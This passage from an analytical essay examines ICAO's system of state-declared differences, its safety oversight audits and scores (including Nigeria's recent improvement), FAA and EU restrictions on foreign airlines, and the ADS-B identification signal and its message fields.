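Some of these problems remain. In the 2025 slides that give the figure of 188, ICAO lists limited technology, money and staff as obstacles to using the system, and says states need more training. Such problems also affect richer regions. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2025) held a workshop for 15 of its member states on filing differences from the rules on border formalities. Participants discussed how to track differences across several government departments and keep evidence for ICAO's auditors.

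Neither the manual nor the 2013 paper estimates what share of their real departures states report, or how many of those reports are correct. To measure this, inspectors would have to sample the standards, check what each state does in practice and compare the results with its filings. The existing evidence shows that the record had serious gaps in 2013, but not how large they are today.

### Whether many differences mean a weak state

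A country can have a long list of differences without regulating poorly, as Australia shows. Aunty Pru's *Oz ICAO Annexes Compliance* (2024) counts 581 Australian differences from the volume on airport design and operations, but only 34 from the Annex on air traffic services and 7 from the one on search and rescue. The exact totals need some caution because they come from an unofficial Australian aviation site. Airservices Australia, the country's air navigation provider, publishes the lists themselves, apart from the one on security, in *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures*.

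Australia has a large aviation authority and plenty of experience with ICAO, so careful checking probably explains much of its totals. The form of Australian law also adds to the totals. The unofficial count includes 315 differences on heliports, and according to the same source, Australia covers most of this material in guidance rather than regulations. Even if an airport follows such guidance fully, Australia still has to report a difference because the rule is not in its law.

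The number of differences a country files depends on how many departures from the standard it has and what share of them it finds and reports. Suppose one country has 200 departures and reports 90% of them, while another has 600 and reports 10%. The first files 180 differences and the second files 60, so a ranking by filings would wrongly show the first country departing from the standard more often.

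A count of differences also doesn't show how much each one matters. Japan and Nepal both answered no to ICAO's question about old passports, but Japan still had 217 in circulation and Nepal had 1.5 million.

Some governments put considerable effort into deciding what to file. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Council Decision (EU) 2023/746* (2025) describes a formal procedure, adopted by the EU in 2023, for agreeing its position on ICAO standards and the differences its members should notify. In 2021 the EU was already preparing a position on notifying differences from a single part of the Annex on aircraft operations, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)74* (2021). A poor country may therefore file a shorter list than an EU country because nobody has had time to compare the texts line by line, as lawyers may have done for the EU country.

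Conversely, a long list doesn't prove that a state is thorough, and a careful state may also be badly behind. The reasons given, the planned compliance dates and the balance between the three categories are better evidence, and an independent inspection is better still.

### Testing the claim about peer visibility

Peer visibility works as Huang describes in Völkerrechtsblog only if the information is reasonably complete and current, other governments read it, and states care what those governments think.

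The information was often out of date. Before the electronic system, ICAO published differences in printed supplements to the Annexes. In its 2013 paper, ICAO reported cases in which these supplements appeared an average of 22 months after an amendment began to apply, with delays ranging from 8 to 45 months. Article 38 requires the Council to tell other states about differences immediately. ICAO thought the delays might have made the information less valuable and discouraged states from reporting on time.

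Access was also limited. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) described the contents of ICAO's database of audit findings and differences as confidential, with secure access for member states. Governments could still put pressure on one another in private, but passengers, journalists and most researchers lacked the information to do so. ICAO's 2013 paper said that greater transparency "will encourage" states to comply or declare their differences. It presented this effect as an expected result of future reforms, whereas Huang uses it to explain past success.

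ICAO's standards have the near-universal adoption that Huang wants to explain partly because the law counts a silent state as bound. The standards can therefore be close to universal in law even if nobody knows what many governments do in practice. Thaker's figures on border formalities show how wide the gap between law and practice can be.

Making differences visible does matter to pilots and airlines. ICAO requires states to publish significant differences in their Aeronautical Information Publication, the national manual of rules and procedures for pilots. It also holds operators responsible for knowing how local procedures differ from its own. Airlines have a strong reason to read these notices because a crew that misses a local rule may fly the wrong procedure. IATA's use of the US filing on distress tracking shows that airlines also watch the electronic system. IATA keeps a map of which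 countries have adopted the distress tracking standard.

A notice has more influence when its readers can act on it. According to the Omani manual, wrong or missing notices can cause problems with the recognition of licenses, inspections of aircraft on the ground and eventually the right to fly a route. The pressure here comes from the risk of losing access to another country. This supports Trager and colleagues' emphasis on foreign markets more than Huang's emphasis on publicity, though publicity helps other countries decide whom to check.

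A narrower version of Huang's claim holds. Declared differences help crews, airlines and regulators deal safely with rules that vary, and they give ICAO a list of problems to work on. The record does not show that letting other governments see these differences was enough to make states comply.

### The airlines' complaint

Airlines complain that the way ICAO sets deadlines creates many of the exceptions. Ukoha (2025) summarizes their argument in *IATA'S Long Shopping List Of Expectations For 42nd ICAO Assembly*. ICAO adopts a standard, brings it into effect and later starts to apply it. This cycle is long, and certification delays, parts shortages or a global disruption can upset it. Governments then grant exemptions or adopt different national rules, which undermines harmonization and delays the safety benefits.

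An exemption is a government's permission for a particular company or aircraft not to follow a national rule, whereas a difference concerns the state's own rules or practice. An airline with an exemption at home may still have problems abroad, because the countries it flies to or over can apply their own rules.

Distress tracking is the airlines' main example. ICAO has already revised the requirement twice, but IATA still estimated that the number of aircraft in service that did not meet it would peak at around 750 during 2025, partly because manufacturers had not finished certifying and producing the equipment. IATA's *Implementation of New Mandates in Aircraft Operation* (2025) says that governments responded without coordinating, each trying to avoid grounding its airlines. IATA expected the same problem with a system that warns pilots when they may run off the end of a runway, which new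 aircraft would need from January 2026.

The complaint is both that the process is slow and that the deadlines come too soon. Both can be true because ICAO sets a date years in advance and has to pass another amendment to change it. Designing and certifying a commercial aircraft takes at least five to ten years, according to IATA, and production usually continues for another 25 to 30. A date that looked reasonable when the Council voted may be impossible to meet by the time factories need the parts.

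The United States largely agreed in its paper for the 2022 Assembly, *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation*. It said that some dates had not been achievable worldwide from the outset, and its examples included distress tracking, 25-hour cockpit voice recorders and electronic licenses. It suggested studying in advance which steps depend on others, introducing parts of a standard on different dates, and sometimes starting with a Recommended Practice. States are urged, but not required, to report departures from a Recommended Practice, so they could try out a new rule before it became a Standard. But a state in no hurry would have even less reason to begin.

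IATA asked ICAO's 2025 Assembly for a mechanism to set realistic dates and adjust them after events such as a pandemic. ICAO's *Report of the Technical Commission* (2025) records support for realistic dates and for checking that a standard is feasible before adopting it, but also for avoiding unnecessary delays to safety improvements. The report's paragraph on IATA's proposal does not mention the mechanism. Governments had some reason to be careful, since airlines pay for the equipment and therefore have an interest in later deadlines.

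Defenders of exceptions can reply that a rigid standard would be worse. If ICAO allowed no exceptions, a state that missed a deadline would have to ground aircraft, conceal the problem or leave the organization, which Article 95 permits on a year's notice. Declaring a difference lets the state keep flying and following the thousands of other provisions it can meet. It also lets ICAO adopt a demanding standard without waiting for the slowest member. This is a plausible reason why nearly every state has stayed in the system, but it is hard to prove because no comparable aviation body forbids exceptions.

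The reply is much stronger for temporary exceptions than for permanent ones. When states answered ICAO's question about passports, Lebanon expected its last 44,300 old passports to expire in early 2017, and São Tomé and Príncipe expected to need until 2022 for its last 10,000. Other governments could plan around those dates and ask questions if a state missed its date. ICAO's Assembly has long encouraged states to say when they will comply. But a state that leaves the date blank can renew an old difference by confirming that it still applies.

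## Whether audits make weak states stronger

States decide how much to admit when they declare their differences from ICAO's standards, but ICAO also sends auditors to check. Its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) examines governments, not airlines, to see whether they have the laws, staff and procedures to supervise their pilots, aircraft, airports and air traffic controllers. Trager and colleagues want to certify states on AI in a similar way and limit trade with those that fail. Their proposal would be much easier to defend if audits helped weak regulators improve instead of only exposing their failings.

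### From voluntary assessments to continuous monitoring

ICAO began assessing states' oversight of aviation safety in 1996. It did so only at a government's request and kept the reports confidential, so a state with serious failings could avoid scrutiny. Accidents had been rising since the late 1980s, and ICAO expected growing traffic to make the trend worse. In 1998 its members agreed to regular, mandatory audits, which began in 1999.

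The first audits covered pilot licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. In 2005 ICAO added accident investigation, air navigation and airports. In January 2013 it moved to continuous monitoring, in which states submit evidence through a website between visits. ICAO chooses which states to visit based on earlier results, the amount of air traffic and progress on known problems.

ICAO monitors states continuously but rarely visits them. Its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* counts 36 audits from 2022 to 2024, not counting a few narrower ones. At 12 a year, auditors would need 16 years to visit all 193 members. By the end of 2024 they had audited 187 members at least once, but had never audited Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen.

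ICAO also postponed ten activities at states' request in those three years, and there were seven postponements in 2025 alone, according to ICAO's *Insight* (2026), the audit program's newsletter. A published score can therefore be many years old. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took over the audit unit in 2026, told the newsletter that ICAO needs to explore time limits for old results, but it has not decided to adopt any.

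### The eight critical elements

ICAO divides a state's oversight system into eight "critical elements".

| Element | What a state needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | A law that lets officials enforce the rules and gives them access to aircraft, facilities and records |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed national rules that conform to ICAO's Annexes |
| 3. State organization | An aviation authority with enough staff and money |
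| 4. Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications for inspectors, plus initial and refresher training |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Current manuals, equipment and transport for inspectors |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks on people and companies before they may operate |
| 7. Surveillance | Planned inspections after they have started operating |
| 8. Resolving safety issues | A process for getting problems fixed on time, by enforcement if necessary |

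The first five elements cover what a regulator has, and the last three cover what it does. A country can hire a consultant to write a good aviation law, but its regulator has to develop the habit of enforcing that law, including by grounding airlines with politically connected owners.

### How audit questions become a score

The auditors work from a standard list, which contained 790 questions in the 2020 edition. Each question belongs to one critical element and one of eight subject areas, such as airports or accident investigation. The auditors mark it satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. The effective implementation score is the share of applicable questions that a state answers satisfactorily:

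score = 100 × satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions

Suppose 90 of the 790 questions don't apply to a country, mostly because it doesn't design or build aircraft. Of the remaining 700, 400 concern the first five elements and 300 concern the last three (an invented split). If the auditors mark 340 of the 400 and 150 of the 300 as satisfactory, the country's score is 490 ÷ 700, or 70%. ICAO also calculates an implementation score for the last three elements, here 150 ÷ 300, or 50%.

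If the country then writes its missing regulations and manuals and satisfies another 50 questions in the first group, its overall score rises to 540 ÷ 700, or 77%. Its implementation score is still 50%, so the regulator looks considerably stronger without having done any more inspections.

Every question counts equally toward the overall score, so a missing training record can lower it as much as a missing airline inspection. ICAO partly corrects for this with another score, based only on the questions that matter most for operational safety. It also recalculates scores when it changes the list of questions, so a state's score can change even when nothing in the country has.

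### From a finding to a validation visit

If the auditors can't obtain enough evidence that a state complies, they issue a finding and mark the question not satisfactory. The state then proposes a corrective action plan, which ICAO reviews. After carrying out the plan, the state submits evidence, such as a new regulation or inspection reports.

ICAO can check some of this evidence from its offices, mainly when the finding concerns laws, regulations, policies or procedures. For other findings, it may send a team on an ICAO Coordinated Validation Mission to collect evidence in the country. Staff at headquarters then decide whether to close each finding, and the score rises only after they close it.

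In 2025 ICAO identified 2,862 findings, almost three times the 985 it closed after confirming that states had fixed the problems. Many of the closed findings probably came from earlier audits, so these figures do not show what share of problems states fix.

ICAO's *Air Navigation Deficiencies & Significant Safety Concerns (SSCs)* (2025) describes a procedure for problems too urgent for this process. A significant safety concern arises when a state creates an immediate risk to international flights by letting an airline or another organization keep operating without meeting the minimum requirements. A committee confirms or dismisses the concern within 15 days after it is identified. A confirmed concern stays open until the state proves that it has dealt with the danger, and ICAO's public website shows which states have one.

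According to a paper ICAO (2025) prepared for its Assembly, nine concerns were open in six states at the end of 2024: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. ICAO had identified 11 concerns over the previous three years, and states had resolved five.

### What the scores show

The global average was 68.67% at the end of 2024, up from 62.47% in 2014. It covers the 159 states that had received at least one audit or similar activity under continuous monitoring. The Assembly paper gives an average of 67.71% for the same date and does not explain the difference. The two figures may cover different sets of states.

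Measured progress depends on which 2024 figure is used. ICAO announced a global average of 69% for 2025, which is about 1.3 points above the lower 2024 figure but only 0.3 above the higher one. ICAO also counted 86 states with scores of at least 75%, fewer than half of its members.

Accident investigation had the lowest average of any subject area, at 56.05%, while airworthiness had the highest, at 82.5%. Many states lack the laws, staff and money for investigations. A small country may go years without a serious accident, which makes it hard to justify keeping a team of investigators.

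In the table below, the world figures come from ICAO and the African figures come from *ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026), a presentation by the African Civil Aviation Commission (AFCAC). The commission gave no figures for two of the elements.

| Critical element | World, 2014 (%) | World, 2024 (%) | Africa, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | 76.7 |
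| Regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| State organization | 60.8 | 72.6 | – |
| Qualified staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | 59.4 |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | – |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | 61.7 |
| Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | 48.0 |
| Resolving safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 | 37.7 |

Worldwide, scores for the first five elements rose by an average of 9.6 points over the decade, and scores for the last three rose by 3.7. States improved more at writing rules and training staff than at making airlines and airports fix problems.

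Africa's average for all elements was 62.2% in 2025, about seven points below the world's. The comparison is rough because the years and the sets of states differ, and the world average includes African states. African states nearly match the world average on aviation law but are 19 points behind on resolving safety issues.

The weakest regions have also improved. In West and Central Africa, the average for qualified staff rose from 34.5% in 2014 to 61% in 2024, and the average for surveillance from 34.5% to 48.5%. The average for resolving safety issues rose only from 28.5% to 35.7%.

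Over 60% of audited states have an effective system for notifying ICAO of differences between their rules and its standards, according to ICAO, up from fewer than 30% before 2013. Copying other countries' regulations has helped some states improve their own, but 35% of those states have no thorough process for updating them when ICAO amends an Annex.

### Repeat audits

The best test of whether audits help a state is how its score changes at the next audit. ICAO compared each state's successive audits between 2014 and 2024. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. The overall average was a gain of 4.9 points, which ICAO takes as a sign that the program has a positive effect.

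The evidence that audits help weak states improve is weaker than it looks. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 50 of 89 repeat audits would still show a rise about one time in seven. States with unusually bad results also tend to do better the next time, even if nothing has changed, because part of a bad result is bad luck. There is also no comparison group of similar states that ICAO did not audit.

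The falls matter as much as the rises. A 15-point drop could mean that trained inspectors had left, ICAO's list had changed or the second team of auditors was stricter. A good score may not last, so anyone who relies on one needs to know how old it is.

### How Nigeria's score rose from 70% to 91%

Nigeria scored 70.12% in an audit in August and September 2023. Its score was 91.45% at the close of an ICAO validation mission from 15 to 22 April 2026, according to *NIGERIA RECORDS 91.4% IN AVIATION SAFETY RATING AS ICAO CONCLUDES ICVM AUDIT* (2026) by the NCAA, Nigeria's aviation regulator. The NCAA noted that ICAO still had to review the result. In November, allAfrica's *Nigeria Scores 91.30 Percent in Icao Safety Audit As Keyamo Commends Nama* (2026) reported a score of 91.30%.

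Chris Najomo, head of the Nigeria Civil Aviation Authority (NCAA), listed the changes as the mission began. Sumaina (2026), in *Aviation Safety Oversight*, reports that more than 100 inspectors trained in Italy and Dubai, and that others learned on the job under an agreement with Rwanda's aviation authority. The NCAA bought software to handle licenses and pilots' medical records, and set up a process for writing ICAO's amendments into national rules on time. It also put the international airports through a five-stage certification.

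Airports account for much of the rise. African Pilot's *Nigerian Airports Take a Major Leap as ICAO Recognises Safety Advancements* (2026) reports that Nigeria's airport score rose from 57.5% to a preliminary 95.16%, and that all five of its international airports are certified for the first time. The 2023 auditors had marked 53 airport questions not satisfactory. These figures fit a total of about 124 applicable airport questions, with satisfactory answers rising from 71 to 118. If about 700 questions applied to Nigeria across all areas, airports account for nearly a third of the improvement.

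Nigeria also had help from ICAO's regional office, which sent assistance teams in September 2025 and February 2026. The second team focused on the four areas with the most unresolved questions, according to African Pilot (2026). Experts from the Banjul Accord Group Aviation Safety Oversight Organisation (BAGASOO), which Nigeria shares with its neighbors, helped before and during the validation mission.

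This case is good evidence that a state can improve quickly. The state had a list of specific faults, a plan for fixing each, money, outside help and a fixed date for the next inspection. But nobody can tell from one country which of these mattered most, and much of the account comes from officials whose work the auditors were assessing.

The score also may not fully capture the country's safety. After the validation mission, ICAO raised a significant safety concern about Nigeria, which the country has since resolved. A state can thus answer nine questions in ten satisfactorily and still have a problem that puts flights at immediate risk. Omobola (2026), in *Keyamo pushes for 99% ICAO safety rating, tasks NAMA, NCAA*, reports that some air navigation questions remain unresolved and that the aviation minister now wants a score of at least 99%.

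Nigeria may find it harder to keep its score than to earn it. *Safety Concerns Grow As NCAA Halts Critical Training For Aviation Workers* (Babalola, 2026) reports that in October 2026 aviation workers alleged that the NCAA had failed to carry out approved staff training. Some also questioned whether certain inspectors' professional licenses were current. If the workers are right, Nigeria is already neglecting one of the things that raised its score. A full audit in a few years would be a better test than the minister's target.

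### Whether scores predict accidents

ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents since 1975 with a projection that multiplies each year's traffic by the lowest annual accident rate between 1975 and 1999. Accidents fell well below the projection after the audits began in 1999.

The projection doesn't show how many accidents the audits prevented. It assumes that without them the accident rate would never have fallen below its previous low, even as aircraft, cockpit warning systems and navigation improved. ICAO acknowledges that technology and other oversight measures contributed. It also started the program after a bad period, so accidents might have fallen anyway.

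Comparing regions has similar problems. The African Civil Aviation Commission puts Africa's accident rate at 3.39 per million departures, and ICAO's figure for the world in 2025 is 2.2. Africa also has lower audit scores, which fits the idea that good oversight prevents accidents. But a poorer region is also likely to have older aircraft, fewer radio landing aids and less money for runways, each of which could raise the accident rate, and poverty makes it harder to pay inspectors. A study would have to separate the effect of oversight from those of income, terrain, weather and the age of the fleet.

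Reverse causation is also possible, since a crash may lead a government to hire inspectors or lead ICAO to send auditors sooner. It is also unclear which state's score to use. If a Kenyan airliner crashes in India, the Kenyan regulator supervised the airline, but Indian controllers and an Indian airport may have played a part.

Accidents are so rare that one country's record provides almost no evidence. Suppose a country's airlines make 50,000 flights a year. At the world rate of 2.2 accidents per million departures, they would have one accident about every nine years. If weak oversight doubled the rate, they would have one every four or five years. Over ten years, about a third of such countries would have no accident at the world rate, and about one in nine would have none at double that rate. At the 2025 rate of 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures, a country of this size would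 have a fatal accident about every 180 years.

Even worldwide accident totals vary widely from year to year. AIN's *ICAO Safety Report Urges Global Action as Traffic Hits Record Levels* (2025) gives 66 accidents in 2023 and 95 in 2024, and ICAO counted 85 in 2025. The quality of regulation cannot have changed enough in those years to explain the swing. Fatal accidents fell from 10 to 4 between 2024 and 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people.

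A better study would pool many countries over many years and check whether accident rates fell after scores rose, compared with similar countries whose scores did not change. ICAO is short of auditors, so some states have to wait. If ICAO chose at random which of several equally risky states to audit first, researchers could compare the early group with those still waiting. For now, it is reasonable to believe that inspecting airlines makes them safer, but researchers cannot estimate how many lives a ten-point rise in a state's score would save.

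### Publication and access to markets

Governments care about published scores. Nigeria's president welcomed the 91.45% the day after the mission ended, according to State House (2026), the presidential website. A leader who takes credit for a good score will find it awkward to explain a bad one. That gives officials a reason to fix problems, but also to start with the questions that are easiest to pass.

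The number of significant safety concerns in Africa fell from 15 in 2012 to one in 2021, then rose to three by 2023 and has stayed there. ICAO was publicizing such concerns during much of this period, but it was also giving technical help, and foreign governments were restricting airlines. The fall is encouraging, though the figures don't show which of these caused it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began making its own assessments of foreign regulators in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. It puts a country in Category 1 if its oversight meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

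The European Union goes further: since March 2006 it has published a list of airlines that it bans from its airspace or allows only under restrictions. The European Commission, with advice from national experts, can ban all the airlines a government has certified if it decides that the government cannot supervise them properly.

| Country | Measure | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | US Category 2 | January 2014 | April 2015 |
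| Mexico | US Category 2 | May 2021 | September 2023 |
| Thailand | US Category 2 | December 2015 | April 2025 |
| Indonesia | EU list | July 2007 | June 2018 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | EU list | March 2006 | Still listed in 2025 |

India's case is the clearest sign that the threat of a downgrade can work. India's cabinet approved 75 more full-time inspectors less than two weeks before the FAA announced the downgrade, when the government already knew about the problems. The country regained its Category 1 rating 14 months after the downgrade. Mexico changed its aviation law while trying to regain the same rating.

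In Thailand, access to nearby markets seems to have mattered more than the US safety rating. After an audit in early 2015, ICAO issued a significant safety concern, and Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand created a new regulator and recertified its international airlines, and ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017. The US rating took more than seven years longer to recover. Thai Airways had ended its only US route before the downgrade, so Thailand had little US business to lose.

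By 2025, Congolese airlines had been on the EU's list of banned airlines for 19 years. The country also has one of the significant safety concerns still open. The ban may still protect European passengers, but it has not been enough to produce a working regulator.

The five cases are consistent with the idea that restrictions work best on governments that have both valuable routes to protect and the money to make repairs, as India, Mexico and Thailand did. But five cases are too few to prove much, since other countries might show a different pattern.

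### Technical assistance

Help can fall far short, as it has in the three African states with open concerns. ICAO opened the concerns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia in 2022 and in Zimbabwe in 2023. The concerns involve the paths pilots follow when they can't see the ground. These states lack documents proving that someone has flown the paths to check that they clear hills and buildings, or has tested the radio aids that guide aircraft along them.

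ICAO and regional bodies helped these governments write corrective plans, held a workshop and sent missions to win political support, but all three concerns were still open in October 2025. ICAO reports that the regulators have too few specialists and that test flights are expensive for countries with small budgets. Some air navigation providers have no access to a certified test aircraft. ICAO also blames poor coordination and, in some cases, governments that don't give safety oversight enough priority.

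A workshop cannot solve most of these problems. Advice works when a government's main problem is not knowing what to do, but a country that needs a test aircraft for two weeks needs a way to hire one. ICAO suggests that the air navigation industry's African association set up a shared service for this. The assistance Nigeria received was more useful partly because Nigeria could pay to act on it.

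### Oversight shared among neighbors

Small states can also pool their inspectors. A regional safety oversight organization may train staff, write model regulations or carry out inspections for its members. Such organizations exist in several regions, including West Africa, East Africa, Central America and the Pacific. Sharing makes sense when each country needs a specialist for only a few weeks a year.

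Each state remains legally responsible for its own safety oversight, even if it delegates inspections to a regional body. ICAO warns that the state still needs enough people to deal with that body and act on its reports. Africa's lowest score is for resolving safety issues, and a regional inspector usually cannot fine or ground an airline.

West Africa's record is mixed. Nigeria and Liberia both belong to BAGASOO, a regional body that shares aviation safety experts among its members. Nigeria's audit score rose by 21 points, while Liberia's safety concern remained open. The shared experts may have helped both countries, but they did not make up for the difference in what the two governments could spend.

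A joint regulator's weaknesses can also affect every member state. Six Eastern Caribbean states rely on one aviation authority, and when the FAA downgraded it in 2020, all six lost their Category 1 rating.

ICAO now offers to assess regional bodies so that governments know how far to trust them. The program is voluntary, and the bodies pay for it. The first assessment under the program's current form, in October 2024, covered the East African organization's general capabilities and its work on airworthiness. ICAO plans to assess another African body by the end of 2026. Until it has assessed more bodies and compared their member countries with similar non-members, the case for regional oversight rests mainly on the obvious savings.

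### Whether restrictions punish poor states

Critics argue that bans and downgrades punish countries for being poor. An airline that loses its European routes loses foreign currency, and its government loses fees that could have paid for inspectors. Foreign airlines may take over the routes and keep them after the ban ends. A ban on every airline from a country also penalizes airlines that have spent heavily on safety, and it doesn't protect local passengers, who still fly on the same aircraft at home.

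Defenders reply that a passenger in Brussels can't inspect a foreign airline's maintenance, which is the job of the airline's home regulator. If the regulator can't do it, the passenger faces the same risk whether the reason is poverty or neglect. Defenders can also point to India, where officials decided to hire inspectors while facing the threat of a downgrade and might otherwise have put it off.

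Both arguments have force because restrictions are meant both to protect foreign passengers and to prompt reform. A ban protects passengers if it is accurate and up to date, but it leads to reform only if the government can afford to respond. Suppose a ban costs a country $20 million a year and a working inspectorate would cost $5 million. A government with money would pay for the inspectorate at once. A government whose entire aviation budget is $3 million could not, even though the investment would pay for itself within months. A loan might enable that government to build the inspectorate, but a bigger penalty would not.

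Some restrictions do less damage than others. The EU can remove a well-run airline from its list while keeping the ban on the rest of the country's airlines, as it did in 2009 for Garuda, Indonesia's national airline. This gives companies a reason to invest in safety even when their government is slow to act, but it is expensive because European officials have to examine the airline themselves instead of relying on its regulator. The Category 2 rule is milder in another way. It allows existing flights to continue, which preserves some of the income the country needs to recover.

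## Whether every state can share one identification signal

Identifying an aircraft in flight depends more on equipment than on the laws and staff that safety audits examine. Aviation has come close to a single world standard for this with Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), the signal that the United States offered as a substitute for distress tracking. Nearly all states use the same message format, but they have disagreed over which aircraft must send the signal, how accurate it has to be and when the requirement should begin. Many states also lacked a network to receive it.

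### From the aircraft to the controller's screen

Older systems find aircraft from the ground. Primary radar sends out a pulse and detects the reflection. Secondary radar sends a query, and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code and an altitude. With ADS-B, the aircraft works out its own position and announces it without waiting for a query:

1. A receiver on the aircraft computes its position from the signals of navigation satellites, usually GPS.
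2. The aircraft's electronics add its identity, altitude and speed, and an estimate of how far the position can be trusted.
3. A transmitter broadcasts this information about once a second.
4. A ground station or a satellite receives the broadcast and forwards it to an air traffic control center.
5. Software at the center merges the report with any radar data and shows the controller one symbol for each aircraft.

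The main US rule is the FAA's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance--Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Performance Requirements To Support Air Traffic Control* (2010). It allows at most two seconds between measuring an aircraft's position and transmitting it, and the equipment must correct for all but 0.6 seconds of that delay. An airliner flies about 250 meters a second, so a 0.6-second uncorrected delay would put it about 150 meters from its reported position.

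Radar typically updates an aircraft's position only every 5 to 12 seconds, according to Aviation Today's *Coming Off the Production Line*. It also becomes less precise with distance, while the accuracy of ADS-B does not depend on distance from the receiver. ADS-B helps most where there is no radar, because controllers there otherwise rely on pilots' position reports and have to keep aircraft far apart. The FAA cites routes that controllers used to keep as much as 90 nautical miles (167 km) apart, but that needed only 20 nautical miles (37 km) between them with ADS-B.

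### The fields of a message

An aircraft spreads its information over several kinds of message. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 92 to Annex 10, Volume III* (2024) lists separate types for position in the air, position on the ground, speed, identification and emergencies, among others. Each message is 112 bits long. A message giving an airborne position has these fields:

| Field | Bits | Content |
|---|---|---|
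| Format | 5 | Marks the message as an ADS-B broadcast |
| Capability | 3 | What the transponder can do |
| Aircraft address | 24 | Which aircraft sent the message |
| Message type | 5 | Airborne position, with a code for its reliability |
| Surveillance status | 2 | Whether there is an alert, such as an emergency |
| Flag | 1 | Depends on the version of the equipment standard |
| Altitude | 12 | Height of the aircraft |
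| Time | 1 | Whether the position is synchronized to standard time |
| Position format | 1 | "Even" or "odd" |
| Latitude | 17 | Position within a zone |
| Longitude | 17 | Position within a zone |
| Checksum | 24 | Reveals errors in transmission |

Seventeen bits can distinguish 131,072 latitudes. Spread from pole to pole, these would be about 150 meters apart, which is too coarse for landing aircraft. The message therefore gives the latitude only within a zone about 670 kilometers tall, so the values are about five meters apart. The receiver works out which zone the aircraft is in by comparing even and odd messages, which use zones of slightly different sizes, and finding the only location that fits both.

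### How states assign aircraft addresses

An aircraft's 24-bit address stays the same for as long as the aircraft remains on one country's register, unlike a pilot's call sign, which may change with every flight. ICAO's guidance for African states, *Registration of Aircraft Addresses with Mode S Transponders*, puts the number of usable addresses at 16,777,214, which is every combination of 24 bits except all zeros and all ones.

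ICAO gives each state a block of 24-bit addresses that begin with the same bits, and the state assigns one to each suitably equipped aircraft it registers. If the first *k* bits are fixed, the block contains 2²⁴⁻ᵏ addresses. Kenya's addresses begin with the 12 bits 000001001100, so Kenya has 2¹², or 4,096. Ethiopia also has 4,096, while Germany has 262,144 and the United States has 1,048,576. A receiver can tell from the first bits of an address which country registered the aircraft, without consulting a database.

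The smallest blocks had only 1,024 addresses, and some states were running short. In March 2024 ICAO's Council doubled these blocks to 2,048 by freeing one more bit, so a country such as Estonia could keep its existing addresses and gain 1,024 more. A state can ask for more once it has assigned at least 75% of its block. ICAO also warned that states may need to withhold addresses from some drones, because many drones broadcasting on the same frequency could interfere with the tracking of other aircraft.

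Keeping addresses correct takes more work than issuing them. ICAO reports that several aircraft have broadcast identical addresses. This can happen when a technician enters the wrong number, or when an aircraft moves to another country's register and keeps its old address. The collision-avoidance system on airliners relies on every address being unique. According to ICAO's guidance, a duplicate can seriously degrade the system or even disable it. ICAO recommends checking addresses after major maintenance and after every change of register.

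The 2024 amendment requires states to publish a procedure for assigning addresses and to take measures to ensure that their aircraft use the right ones. ICAO expected negligible costs but thought the affected states would need two to three years. ICAO can also issue a temporary address when a national authority is too slow, so a backlog there need not keep an airline's aircraft on the ground.

### Two radio links in the United States

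Most of the world uses 1090 megahertz for ADS-B. The FAA requires that frequency at and above 18,000 feet but lets aircraft below that height use a different link, the Universal Access Transceiver (UAT), on 978 megahertz. The FAA wanted UAT for small private aircraft because it can also carry weather reports and other flight information to the cockpit, which the 1090 link lacks the capacity to do.

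Aircraft using different links cannot receive each other's messages directly. The United States therefore built a service in which ground stations rebroadcast messages from one frequency on the other. This works only within range of a station, so a country without a ground network could not copy it.

During the consultation on the 2010 rule, pilots asked whether UAT would work in Canada and Mexico. The FAA replied that other states were free to adopt UAT because its standard followed ICAO's rules. However, *ADS-B* (2019), from the American pilots' association AOPA, reports that only the United States allowed it. An American aircraft owner who had installed only UAT met the US rule at lower altitudes but not Mexico's rule, which required the 1090 link from January 2020.

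The choice of link also affected privacy. Many pilots objected that a permanent address would let anyone follow their flights. UAT can broadcast a random temporary address when a pilot is flying visually and not using air traffic services, but the 1090 equipment that the FAA required could not. The FAA answered that there is no right to privacy in US airspace, but it still allowed the random addresses. It warned that pilots who used them would lose air traffic services and the better search and rescue that ADS-B makes possible.

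### Equipment versions and accuracy

Equipment for the 1090 link comes in four versions, numbered 0 to 3. When the FAA proposed its rule in 2007, it intended to require version 1. RTCA, the US nonprofit that writes the technical standards, then revised the standard in response to comments, and the final rule required version 2. The FAA later amended the rule to also accept version 3 (FAA, 2023).

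A new version can change the meaning of existing bits. In the first two versions, the one-bit flag in the table above shows whether the aircraft has a single antenna. In version 2, it is part of the estimate of how reliable the position is. A receiver therefore needs to know an aircraft's version to interpret the message fully, although the address and position are in the same place in every version.

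Countries set different accuracy requirements mainly because they wanted to use the signal for different things. Aviation Today compares three of them:

| | United States | Europe | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation the signal had to support | 2 nautical miles, on some parallel approaches | 3 nautical miles | 5 nautical miles |
| Limit on position error | 0.2 nautical miles | 0.6 nautical miles | Older, less demanding equipment accepted |
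| Versions accepted before 2017 | 2 | 2 | 0, 1 and 2 |

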